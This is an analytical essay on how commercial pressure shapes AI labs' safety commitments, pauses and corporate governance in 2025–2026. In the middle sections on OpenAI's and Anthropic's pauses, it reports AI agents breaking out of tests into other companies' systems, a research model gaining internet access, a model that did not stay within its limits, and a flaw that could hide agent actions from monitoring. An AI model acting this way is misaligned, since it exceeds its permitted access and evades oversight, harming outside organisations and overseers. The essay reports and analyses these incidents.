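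In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the post that gave the figures, Anthropic said it would expect its measurements to shift if companies coordinated on pacing, but it did not say in which direction. If it meant the safety share would rise, competition is one reason the share is so low.

Anthropic has since moved more staff to safety work. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that more than 100 employees would join projects on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, in addition to dozens of technical staff who had already transferred, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Zvi notes that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so the new group is about 2% of the staff. The loss to product development is probably larger than that suggests, because the new group includes some senior technical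 leaders and the earlier one came mainly from teams that train and run models. Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the changes. The transfers are evidence that a company under heavy commercial pressure can still move resources towards safety, though Anthropic made them after months of public criticism.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, the day after it released GPT-4.1. The framework sets out which dangerous capabilities OpenAI tests for and which safeguards it requires before release. The new version added that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards".

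OpenAI set conditions for any adjustment. It would first confirm that the risks in the world had changed, then announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

The reasoning is strongest when two models have the same dangerous capability. If anyone can already use a rival's model to design a pathogen, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model mainly send dangerous users to the rival. OpenAI also loses legitimate customers, and the public gains little. The argument is weaker if OpenAI's model reaches new users, performs better, or would still be available after the rival fixed its own. An attacker also has two chances to find a weakness if both models have poor safeguards.

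The clause could also lower standards step by step. Suppose OpenAI and a second company both have safeguards worth 80 on an invented scale, and a third releases a dangerous model with safeguards of 40. OpenAI lowers its own to 60, still more protective than the third company's. The second company now has two less careful rivals, so it lowers its safeguards to 55. Each can say that it added little to an existing danger, but OpenAI's safeguards have dropped by a quarter and the second company's by almost a third.

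Anthropic had written a similar clause before OpenAI did. In October 2024 it wrote that if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" because its own addition to the risk would be small. Both clauses are explicit evidence that rivals' behaviour can change a company's rules, but they do not show that either company has weakened a safeguard in response to a rival. OpenAI promised to announce any such decision publicly, which would make it easier to notice.

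The same rewrite removed persuasion from the dangers the framework tracks, less than a year after GPT-4o's borderline rating. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its usage policies and its rules for model behavior. The change made persuasive models easier to release, but there is no good evidence that OpenAI made it to gain on a rival. OpenAI could reasonably have decided that persuasion was hard to measure or less likely than a biological attack to cause mass deaths.

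### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy went further than most later frameworks. The company wrote that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The public mostly remembered this promise to pause, but, as itbb points out, the policy also let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers didn't match them.

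Anthropic had weakened the policy before. It originally promised to define the safeguards for its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time its models reached the third. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under third-level safeguards in May 2025 without having done everything it had promised for the fourth. A spokesperson called the 2023 version of the policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that it had defined which capabilities would require the fourth level. It had not published the detailed warning signs it had also promised. The timing shows only that Anthropic released the model after relaxing a requirement. Anthropic may have found the original plan impractical, since it is difficult to design tests for models that don't exist.

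Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic replaced it with a roadmap of safety goals it called ambitious but nonbinding, regular risk reports and, in some cases, outside review. It also separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. According to TIME, Anthropic still said it would delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It could therefore continue development despite a significant risk if its leaders believed it was behind.

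Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave competition as a reason, telling TIME that it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". If a careful company stops and careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace. Anthropic also cited the lack of regulation, the difficulty of measuring dangerous capabilities, and its belief that no company could build some safeguards alone. Those reasons would have been less pressing if Anthropic had been willing to fall behind.

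This is the clearest case in which a company says that competition changed its rules. It is much harder to show that investors caused the change. Anthropic raised $30 billion the same month, at a valuation of $380 billion. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* (2026) compares this with a valuation of about $4 billion when the company made the promise, but says the timing doesn't prove causation. Anthropic would have had reason to fear losing its lead even without a funding round.

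The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, largely accepted Anthropic's reasoning. It found that the company had not lowered any existing safeguards, and thought it was better for Anthropic to be honest about its limits than to make a promise it would not keep. Anthropic's policy was meant to encourage other companies to raise their standards, but the Centre warned that those that had modelled their frameworks on it might now follow Anthropic's retreat and lower theirs.

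Critics still count the change against the company. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes an exchange in which Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, questioned what kind of company Anthropic is. His examples included the rewrite, Anthropic's large compute deals, its spending on faster AI research, and a second, weaker framework that he said put no binding limits on how Anthropic uses models internally. Amodei answered with a list of decisions that had cost the company money. That is a fair reply to the claim that Anthropic always puts sales first, but it does not restore an obligation that outsiders could hold the company to.

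Anthropic can still pause without the obligation, and it has since voluntarily delayed training a new model. But its managers can now decide against a delay without breaking a published promise, including when a rival's progress makes waiting most damaging to the business.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic acknowledged in its draft prospectus that safety research competes with model development for limited compute, money and skilled researchers. It described the returns on safety spending as unclear and did not disclose the amount there, according to The Indian Express. In the public version, Anthropic also warned that stronger safeguards could delay new models and hurt its competitive position.

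In these warnings, Anthropic acknowledges that safety and sales can conflict. The warnings do not prove that it has sacrificed safety to sales, because companies have a legal reason to list anything that might go wrong. But companies are also under pressure to reassure investors, which gives them a reason to understate risks. Zvi thinks the filing downplays both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety.

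Anthropic also argues that it needs more powerful models to make AI safer, even though greater power makes dangerous behaviour more likely. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* calls this the central paradox of the prospectus. Researchers do need advanced models to study problems that weaker ones don't have, but the same argument justifies almost any new model, because the next one will always have problems that earlier ones didn't. In September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down together, and ten days later Anthropic released what it called its best model. The release was consistent with a call for a joint slowdown, and work on the model must have begun much earlier. It also meant that Anthropic gave up no sales while it waited for the others.

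The prospectus contains a more concrete conflict, between earning revenue and enforcing Anthropic's rules. Between 5% and 7% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers that it later found had broken its usage policies or commercial terms. Revenue for the period was $33.242 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026), so these customers brought in about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

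Not all of this money came from dangerous use. A company that breaks a commercial term might be reselling Claude without permission, and a customer that breaks a rule once may do legitimate work the rest of the time. The estimate also leaves out customers Anthropic failed to catch. It therefore doesn't measure the revenue from harmful use or how much Anthropic would lose by enforcing its rules perfectly.

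Anthropic keeps earning money from these customers while it investigates them, before it restricts or blocks their access. At the third quarter's rate, 6% of revenue is about $340 million a month, so Anthropic earns more from a slow investigation than from a quick one. Refusing all these customers from the start would have cost it between $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion, assuming it keeps about two-thirds of their revenue after serving and selling costs. That would have roughly doubled its operating loss of $1.26 billion for the nine months.

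Investigating before closing an account is reasonable because a false accusation could shut down a hospital's software or a company's customer service, and investigators may learn more about an attacker by watching for a while. The filing doesn't show that Anthropic delays enforcement to collect revenue. Anthropic told investors that it expected the share to fall as enforcement improved, and that this could slow its growth. Comparing how long it takes to act against small and large customers suspected of the same offence would be a useful test of whether revenue affects enforcement.

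### Whether safety grades follow commercial pressure

Several groups grade developers' safety practices. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from powerful technology, publishes the AI Safety Index, for which independent experts grade companies' testing, safeguards, governance and openness. The index converts letter grades to numbers, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F. The table compares the July and December 2025 editions.

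| Developer | July 2025 | December 2025 | Main sources of money in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | AI sales and investors |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | AI sales and investors |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | Google's advertising |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | Investors and lenders |
| Zhipu | 0.62 | 1.12 | Investors and AI sales |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | Advertising |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | A hedge fund |
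| Alibaba | Not graded | 0.98 | Online shopping and cloud services |

Anthropic and OpenAI depend more on AI sales than Google and Meta do, but they score better on safety, which is evidence against such dependence being the main cause of poor safety practice. Most grades also rose in the second half of 2025, when competition was intense enough for Altman to declare his "code red". Meta could afford more safety work than Anthropic, so its low grade probably reflects its leaders' priorities more than a shortage of money.

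The best overall grade in the index was a C+, and no company scored higher than a D for its plans to prevent a loss of control over advanced AI. The index does not measure commercial pressure, and eight companies are too few to separate its effect from other influences. The experts also give credit for published policies and reports, which a company can improve without making its models safer.

SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates how companies manage risk, judged Anthropic differently. It cut the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5 in October 2024 because a new version of Anthropic's policy had replaced measurable limits with vaguer ones. itbb reports a further cut to 1.7 a year later. The Future of Life Institute had meanwhile raised Anthropic from a C to a C+. The ratings can differ because SaferAI concentrates on risk management, while the institute also grades areas such as governance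 and information sharing. A rising or falling grade is therefore weak evidence of what competition has done to safety as a whole.

Grades could still influence competition if customers or investors acted on them. Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion in September 2025 to $965 billion the following May despite its lower SaferAI scores. Investors may never have seen the scores, or may have thought that a vague safety policy would do little harm to sales.

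## Where safety pays, and when companies have given up revenue for it

Anthropic received the highest grade in both 2025 editions of the AI Safety Index, and its revenue grew twelvefold that year. Demand for its programming tools explains much of the growth, but customers also have selfish reasons to want a safe model, one that follows instructions, keeps their data private and doesn't embarrass them in public. Research that makes a model safer in these ways can pay for itself.

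### InstructGPT

OpenAI began selling its InstructGPT models in January 2022. Their predecessor, GPT-3, had learned to continue text from the internet. A customer who asked it to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old might get back a list of similar requests.

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend. In 2017 a group from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and Leike, trained systems on people's choices between two examples of behaviour. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI applied this idea to GPT-3, with the help of about 40 contractors:

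1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict their rankings.
3. The model answered about 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning made answers that the reward model scored highly more likely.

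The reward model gives each answer a score, r. The predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is:

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

An answer that scores one point higher should therefore win about 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher about 88%.

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. When GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of good answers, they still preferred InstructGPT's 71% of the time. They also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size, which would cost far less to run. The extra training for the largest model took under 2% as much computing as GPT-3's original training. OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for its paying customers, and ten months later it launched ChatGPT, which it had trained in nearly the same way.

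The safety research behind InstructGPT cost little and greatly improved the product. But the method mainly taught the model to do what people asked, and some people ask for harmful things. When researchers told InstructGPT and GPT-3 to write something toxic, InstructGPT's answers were more toxic because it followed instructions better.

### What business customers pay for

Customers can push a developer to protect their data. In May 2023 Samsung banned its staff from using ChatGPT and similar tools after engineers pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT. That August OpenAI began selling a version for businesses that included a promise not to train on their data.

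Businesses also pay for a model's mistakes. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because its chatbot had misinformed him about a discount for bereaved travellers. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The sum was small, but a bank or hospital could lose far more from a similar error.

Buyers still report problems with reliability and security, according to Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*. But many have done little to protect themselves. In IBM's 2025 study of organisations that had suffered data breaches, 13% had had an AI model or application breached, and 97% of those lacked proper controls on access to their AI.

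These risks grow as customers let models act without supervision. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Harrison Rolfes called safety central to Anthropic's brand. He warned that if a model goes beyond its instructions, it could bring lawsuits, higher security costs and a loss of business customers' trust.

However, some safeguards reduce sales. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's claim that rivals sometimes use Anthropic's strict biological safeguards as a selling point against it. A biologist whose legitimate question goes unanswered may well switch to another model, even if the safeguard protects everyone else.

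Safety may appeal more to job applicants than to customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi likes the idea but worries that applicants may praise a practice mainly because they want the job. Rivals would then overestimate how much it helps with recruiting.

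### Harm that customers don't see

Suppose a customer sends a model 10 million requests a year, and the model makes an ordinary mistake in one of every 1,000. The customer sees 10,000 mistakes a year, which is plenty of evidence for choosing another supplier.

Suppose the model also causes a disaster once in every 100 billion requests. The customer has only a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing one that year, but if the developer has 5,000 such customers, the chance that at least one of them does is about 39% (1 − e^−0.5). No customer could have discovered the danger from its own use of the model.

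Even customers who know about the danger have little reason to pay for protection against it. If an airline paid extra for a model that was less likely to help someone start a pandemic, its competitors would be just as well protected without paying anything.

The developer has more to lose than any customer, but it can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion builds a model that has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss from it is at most $15 billion.

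| | Loss if the disaster happens | Expected loss at a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Society | $10 trillion | $100 billion |
| The developer's owners, at most | $1.5 trillion | $15 billion |

The owners can lose their whole stake, but limited liability protects their other property. People take too little care when they could not pay for all the harm they might do, which the economist Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem in 1986. A $50 billion safeguard that removed the whole risk would leave society $50 billion better off overall, but owners who cared only about money would refuse to pay for it because it would save them at most $15 billion.

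The same limit applies to delaying a release. By the earlier rough estimate, a six-month delay would cost Anthropic $13.6 billion in revenue if it lost half of a new model's sales, and $27.1 billion if it lost them all. If the delay removed the risk, it would be worthwhile for society in either case, but for the owners only if the company lost half the sales.

The owners' expected loss depends on the company's value. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading and later settled at around $1.3 trillion. The expected loss would be $20 billion at the first value and $13 billion at the second. For a developer worth $5 billion, it would be $50 million. A small company with a dangerous model therefore has much less reason to be careful than a large one.

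A company worth $1.5 trillion could pay for all of a smaller disaster, such as one that did $100 billion of damage, if courts made it. It might pay much less, because victims would have to show what caused the harm and that the company was at fault. Amodei wants to keep the existing liability rules but says they cannot ensure safety on their own. Zvi agrees that they cannot, because the incentives "do not line up".

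In an AI disaster, a pension fund with shares in most large companies would lose money on all of them, not just on its stake in the developer. It might therefore want more caution than is worthwhile just to protect the developer's value. At Anthropic, it could not force the company to be more cautious, because the founders control 50.1% of the votes. But the founders would also have to live through the disaster, and they may care about things other than money.

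### What OpenAI and Anthropic held back in 2026

| Decision | When | How long | What the company gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts access to Mythos | February to June | About four months | General sale of its most capable model |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | February | No fixed end | Military work, including a contract worth up to $200 million |
| OpenAI pauses some training | July and August | Two weeks, but until 28 August for its largest planned run | Progress on new models |
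| Anthropic suspends some cyber tests and higher-risk training | Summer | Several weeks | Research time |
| OpenAI pauses training and internal use of its best models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days | Research time |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | No date given | A release planned for October |
| Anthropic delays training its next model | November to January | At least six weeks | An earlier start on the model |
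| Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models | Announced 30 November | Until its misuse filters improve | Some product launches |

Outsiders have no figures for how much revenue these decisions cost. Revenue was growing so fast for other reasons that a loss of several hundred million dollars could easily have gone unnoticed in the accounts.

### Keeping Mythos from most customers

Anthropic announced Mythos in April but gave it to only about 50 partners, including Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the security company CrowdStrike. It wanted them to find and fix weaknesses in important software before attackers could use the model to exploit them. Zvi's *Claude Mythos* describes it as the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2, in 2019, that its developer did not initially release to the public. Amodei later said that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month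 model lead".

Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* asked whether the talk of danger was marketing, or a cover for a shortage of compute to serve the public. The second suspicion is reasonable, because customers already wanted more than Anthropic could supply, and selling a very large model to everyone might have taken chips from products that were earning well. Anthropic's sales still grew quickly in the second quarter, although most customers could not buy Mythos until June.

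Still, a company that was only short of chips could have sold Mythos at a very high price, without needing to hold it back until it had better cyber safeguards. Zvi believed Anthropic's account of the danger, partly because Anthropic had identified real bugs and major technology companies were cooperating. He thought the plan would quickly have backfired if the claims had been false.

Anthropic also benefited from its caution. Zvi's *AI #165* says Mythos helped improve the company's relations with the White House, which had been very poor. But the caution gave rivals time to catch up, and in October Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

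### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's relations with the government had broken down in February over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic barred its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and the Trump administration wanted these limits removed. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* reports. This designation can keep a company's products out of contractors' work for the military. Within hours of the designation, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

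The direct loss of $200 million was small, about four days of Anthropic's first-quarter revenue. Losing military contractors as customers could have cost much more, but Anthropic's revenue still more than doubled in the next quarter. The publicity helped the company with consumers, and that weekend Claude became the top free app in Apple's US store.

Anthropic's refusal is the clearest case of voluntary restraint in the table. The customer wanted to buy, a rival was ready to take Anthropic's place, and agreeing would have avoided a fight with the government. However, the dispute was about what people may do with AI, and the refusal did not make the model itself more reliable.

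Amodei's list of costly decisions also includes refusing to sell to companies controlled from China. When Anthropic announced that policy in September 2025, an executive told the Financial Times it would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. That was probably around 5% of Anthropic's revenue for the year. The company gave national security as a main reason, but this is a rare case in which it gave a rough estimate of the revenue it was giving up.

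### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

OpenAI had less choice about its first pause. In July its agents broke out of a test and into another company's systems. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that Altman said this had forced OpenAI to pause training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety.

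Any company in that position would have had good business reasons to stop. The same thing might happen again the next day, and each new victim might sue. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

The second pause began after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that it lasted 11 days. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defences, and its engineers closed the ways out that the agents found. In an earlier review, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had also found weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI said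 it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

Both pauses were mainly about security and dealt with real problems. Neither seems to have helped rivals much. Zvi thought OpenAI's Astra was one reason Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, which included all of the first pause and most of the second.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI more, because it had planned to start selling the model within weeks. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. In OpenAI's tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given.

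That behaviour is dangerous and also a serious product defect. A business that lets a model work in its accounting system wants to know that the model will stay out of the payroll. OpenAI might therefore have held the model back even if it had cared only about sales. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 six days earlier, so some customers who would have chosen the new Astra may have bought Opus instead.

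### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic's summer suspension was also a response to a problem. Its models had entered other organisations' systems during tests, and The Indian Express reported that the company then stopped certain cyber tests and higher-risk training. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and serious preventive controls.

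On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would move the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January. This delay was different because he said no incident had caused it. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted more time to protect the model's weights (the internal numbers that make it work) and to improve its alignment. Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January.

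Protecting the weights is partly self-interest, since a thief who copied them could run the model without paying for the research behind it. Better alignment also helps sales, as it did with InstructGPT. But a company concerned only with revenue might have started training on time and improved its security as it went. Criticism may also have influenced Anthropic. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes prominent safety researchers breaking with the company and more than 100 people protesting outside its headquarters on the day it went public.

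Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, Epoch AI's index rises about 1.6 points in six weeks. If the launch also slips by six weeks, the lost revenue would be between $0.7 billion and $3.4 billion, based on the earlier estimate. The loss would not appear until the model was due, probably in 2027.

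Other delays affected sales sooner. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models and pushed back some launches because its filters against misuse were not good enough. The company had also limited its own staff's use of one model while improving its monitoring.

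Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research into more capable ones. If it trained such a model every two months, the researchers doing that work would be without its best model almost a quarter of the time, though they could still use the previous one. The wait doesn't apply to safety and security research.

Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher after the announcement and closed up 15.9%, at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The gain added roughly $190 billion to the company's value, far more than a six-week delay could plausibly earn or cost it.

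Other factors probably caused much of the rise. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that funds tracking the MSCI stock indexes had to buy Anthropic's shares by the end of that day. Nolan reports weekend rumours, which Anthropic had not confirmed, that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. The shares had also been very volatile since the company listed. At most, the rise suggests that investors did not expect the delay to do much damage.

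Tech Trenches doubts that Anthropic gave up much. The prospectus had already disclosed a training delay of more than a month, apparently the same one, and Anthropic kept releasing products, including new versions of Fable and Mythos in November. Nobody outside the company had seen the original date for the training run, and Anthropic itself decides when its safety work is good enough for training to start. But a false statement in a prospectus could bring legal trouble, so Anthropic probably did move the date.

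Google gave no sign that it would wait. Constantin reports that the day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind attributed recent gains in its Gemini models to self-improvement. METR and other outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic, and they could confirm when Anthropic's training run begins if the company lets them publish the date.

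## Company structures meant to limit the profit motive

Anthropic's managers chose to delay their next model, but they could just as easily have chosen to start on time. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to give other people the power to stop a profitable but dangerous project when managers and investors want it to go ahead. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) call such people guardians. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission could sharply conflict with profit: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

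### OpenAI's non-profit and its cap on returns

OpenAI began as a non-profit whose directors choose their own successors. In its 2018 charter, it said that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It also promised that if a safety-conscious project with similar values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it, which could mean losing most of its business. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI alone decides whether a rival meets this test, and it has never announced that one has.

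In 2019 OpenAI moved its business into a for-profit company that the non-profit's directors controlled. It told investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation" and capped their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and the non-profit would get anything above that.

| Investor's share of profits before the cap | Investor receives | Non-profit receives |
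|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | Nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |

Investors had the usual reasons to want more profit until they reached the cap, so it did little to slow development. It mainly affected how the money would be divided if AGI made OpenAI enormously profitable. OpenAI also loosened the cap. The Economist reported in 2023 that it would rise by 20% a year from 2025. After ten rises, the limit would have been about 620 times the investment, or $6.2 billion in this example.

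### The five days without Altman

The non-profit's directors used their power on 17 November 2023, when they dismissed Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, which had committed up to $13 billion, learned of the decision only minutes before the announcement.

The directors had no legal duty to protect anyone's investment, and investors could not remove them. When an executive told the directors they could not let the company die, one replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission", according to Fried and Reiter.

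Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to follow him unless the board resigned. On 22 November the directors gave in, and all but one of those who had dismissed Altman left the board. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

The directors could have closed OpenAI, but they could not have stopped its staff from doing the same work at Microsoft, which already had rights to the technology and the compute to run it. Many employees had money at stake, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. They may also have trusted Altman more than the directors, who never fully explained why they fired him.

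According to Fried and Reiter, the directors apparently acted partly out of concern about safety. But the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board, blamed it on a breakdown in trust and said that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not led to it. A board that kept a popular chief executive but blocked one clearly dangerous model might face much less resistance.

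Fried and Reiter argue that guardians can defeat their own purpose by doing too much, though critics usually worry that they will do too little. OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023, but he returned, and Sutskever and other researchers known for caution eventually left. In 2021 the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's tried to end sales of its ice cream in Israel. Unilever, the company's owner, responded by giving the Israeli seller permanent rights. These are only two cases, and some of OpenAI's researchers might have left anyway.

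### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation without a profit cap. The non-profit would have become a large shareholder without control. The Japanese investor SoftBank had made some of its funding conditional on ending the cap.

The change needed approval from the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, because they oversee charities. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would keep control. This is the clearest case of anyone using a legal power to stop OpenAI's managers from doing what they wanted, and public officials used it rather than OpenAI's own board.

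OpenAI completed a revised plan in October 2025 that removed the cap on investors' profits. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the business and a right to more shares if the company's value rose enough. Under the old structure, the non-profit would have received all further profit once every investor had reached the cap. It now gets its share of profits from the start, but investors and staff keep most of even the largest gains.

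The attorneys general set several conditions:

- The Foundation appoints every director of the business and can remove any of them.
- On safety and security issues, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
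- The committee's chair cannot sit on the board of the business.
- Most directors of the business must be independent of its management.

These powers are broader than those of Anthropic's trust. But every Foundation director except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, initially also sat on the business's board, so nearly the same people could approve a model in one role and veto it in the other. In Gioino (2026), *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, Fried says he does not think the new structure constrains the directors any more than the old one did.

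Investors have little direct power over the Foundation. Holders of two-thirds of the other shares can remove up to a third of the business's directors in a year, but the Foundation can immediately choose their replacements. The attorneys general can intervene if the Foundation neglects its mission, but Fried and Reiter doubt they will have the means or political influence to do so effectively.

OpenAI has not publicly reported a veto by the safety committee. The committee may have privately pressed for some of the 2026 pauses, which would be easier than fighting management in public.

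Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, challenged its direction in court, arguing that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, had broken a founding agreement. A federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026, Gioino reports. Fried also expects commercial pressure on OpenAI's structure. If the structure prevented the company from listing at a good price, he would not be surprised if it asked the attorneys general to change their agreement.

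### The clause that tied Microsoft's rights to AGI

OpenAI's non-profit board once also had the power to decide when AGI had arrived. Microsoft, an investor, had a licence that covered only technology developed before then, so the board's decision could have cost it a great deal of money. In principle, this would have kept the most powerful systems from a company that wanted to sell them.

But the clause did not prevent OpenAI from selling AGI itself. Declaring AGI could even have made OpenAI richer by ending Microsoft's rights. The clause gave OpenAI something to bargain with, and it could have turned a judgement about safety into a dispute over money.

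In October 2025, the companies gave that decision to outside experts and extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. After that, declaring AGI would have ended OpenAI's revenue payments and some of Microsoft's rights to its research, but not Microsoft's access to the models. Under the April 2026 agreement, a declaration would no longer affect the payments. OpenAI never used the clause.

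### What the law requires of a public benefit corporation

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in their company's charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good.

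The law does not specify how much weight directors must give each interest. If safety staff recommended a three-month delay that would cost $7 billion, directors could accept it because they think the danger is serious, or reject it because they think the company needs the money. Either decision meets the law's test if the directors have informed themselves, have no personal conflict of interest, and have chosen something that at least some people of sound judgement would approve.

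Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. In a private company, they need at least 2% of the shares, which would be worth $25 billion at OpenAI's recent valuation of $1.25 trillion. In a listed company, they need 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less, so about 24,100 Anthropic shares would have been enough at the offer price. Many more people can sue Anthropic now that it is public, but they would still have to show that almost any reasonable person would reject the directors' decision.

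Under Delaware's statute, directors owe no duty to members of the public based on their interest in the company's stated benefit, though someone injured by a model can sue under other laws. A charter can also protect directors who had no conflict of interest from paying damages for balancing competing interests poorly, as OpenAI's does. Fried and Reiter found no court ruling that explains how directors should balance those interests.

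Public benefit corporation law mostly protects directors who want to give up profit. In an ordinary corporation, shareholders could sue directors over a large and obvious sacrifice of profit for the public. Directors of a public benefit corporation have a good defence against such a suit, but hardly anyone can force them to make the sacrifice, and the shareholders who can would also bear most of its cost.

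OpenAI's charter is stricter than the statute because it requires directors to ignore profit on safety questions, while Anthropic's directors may balance profit against safety on such questions. Anthropic said in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the legal form was not enough because it did not make directors accountable to the public or align their incentives with the public's interests.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

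Anthropic created the trust in 2023 to provide that accountability. It has places for five trustees, who serve one-year terms and choose their successors in consultation with the company. The trustees own no shares in Anthropic and receive none of its profits. They include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert.

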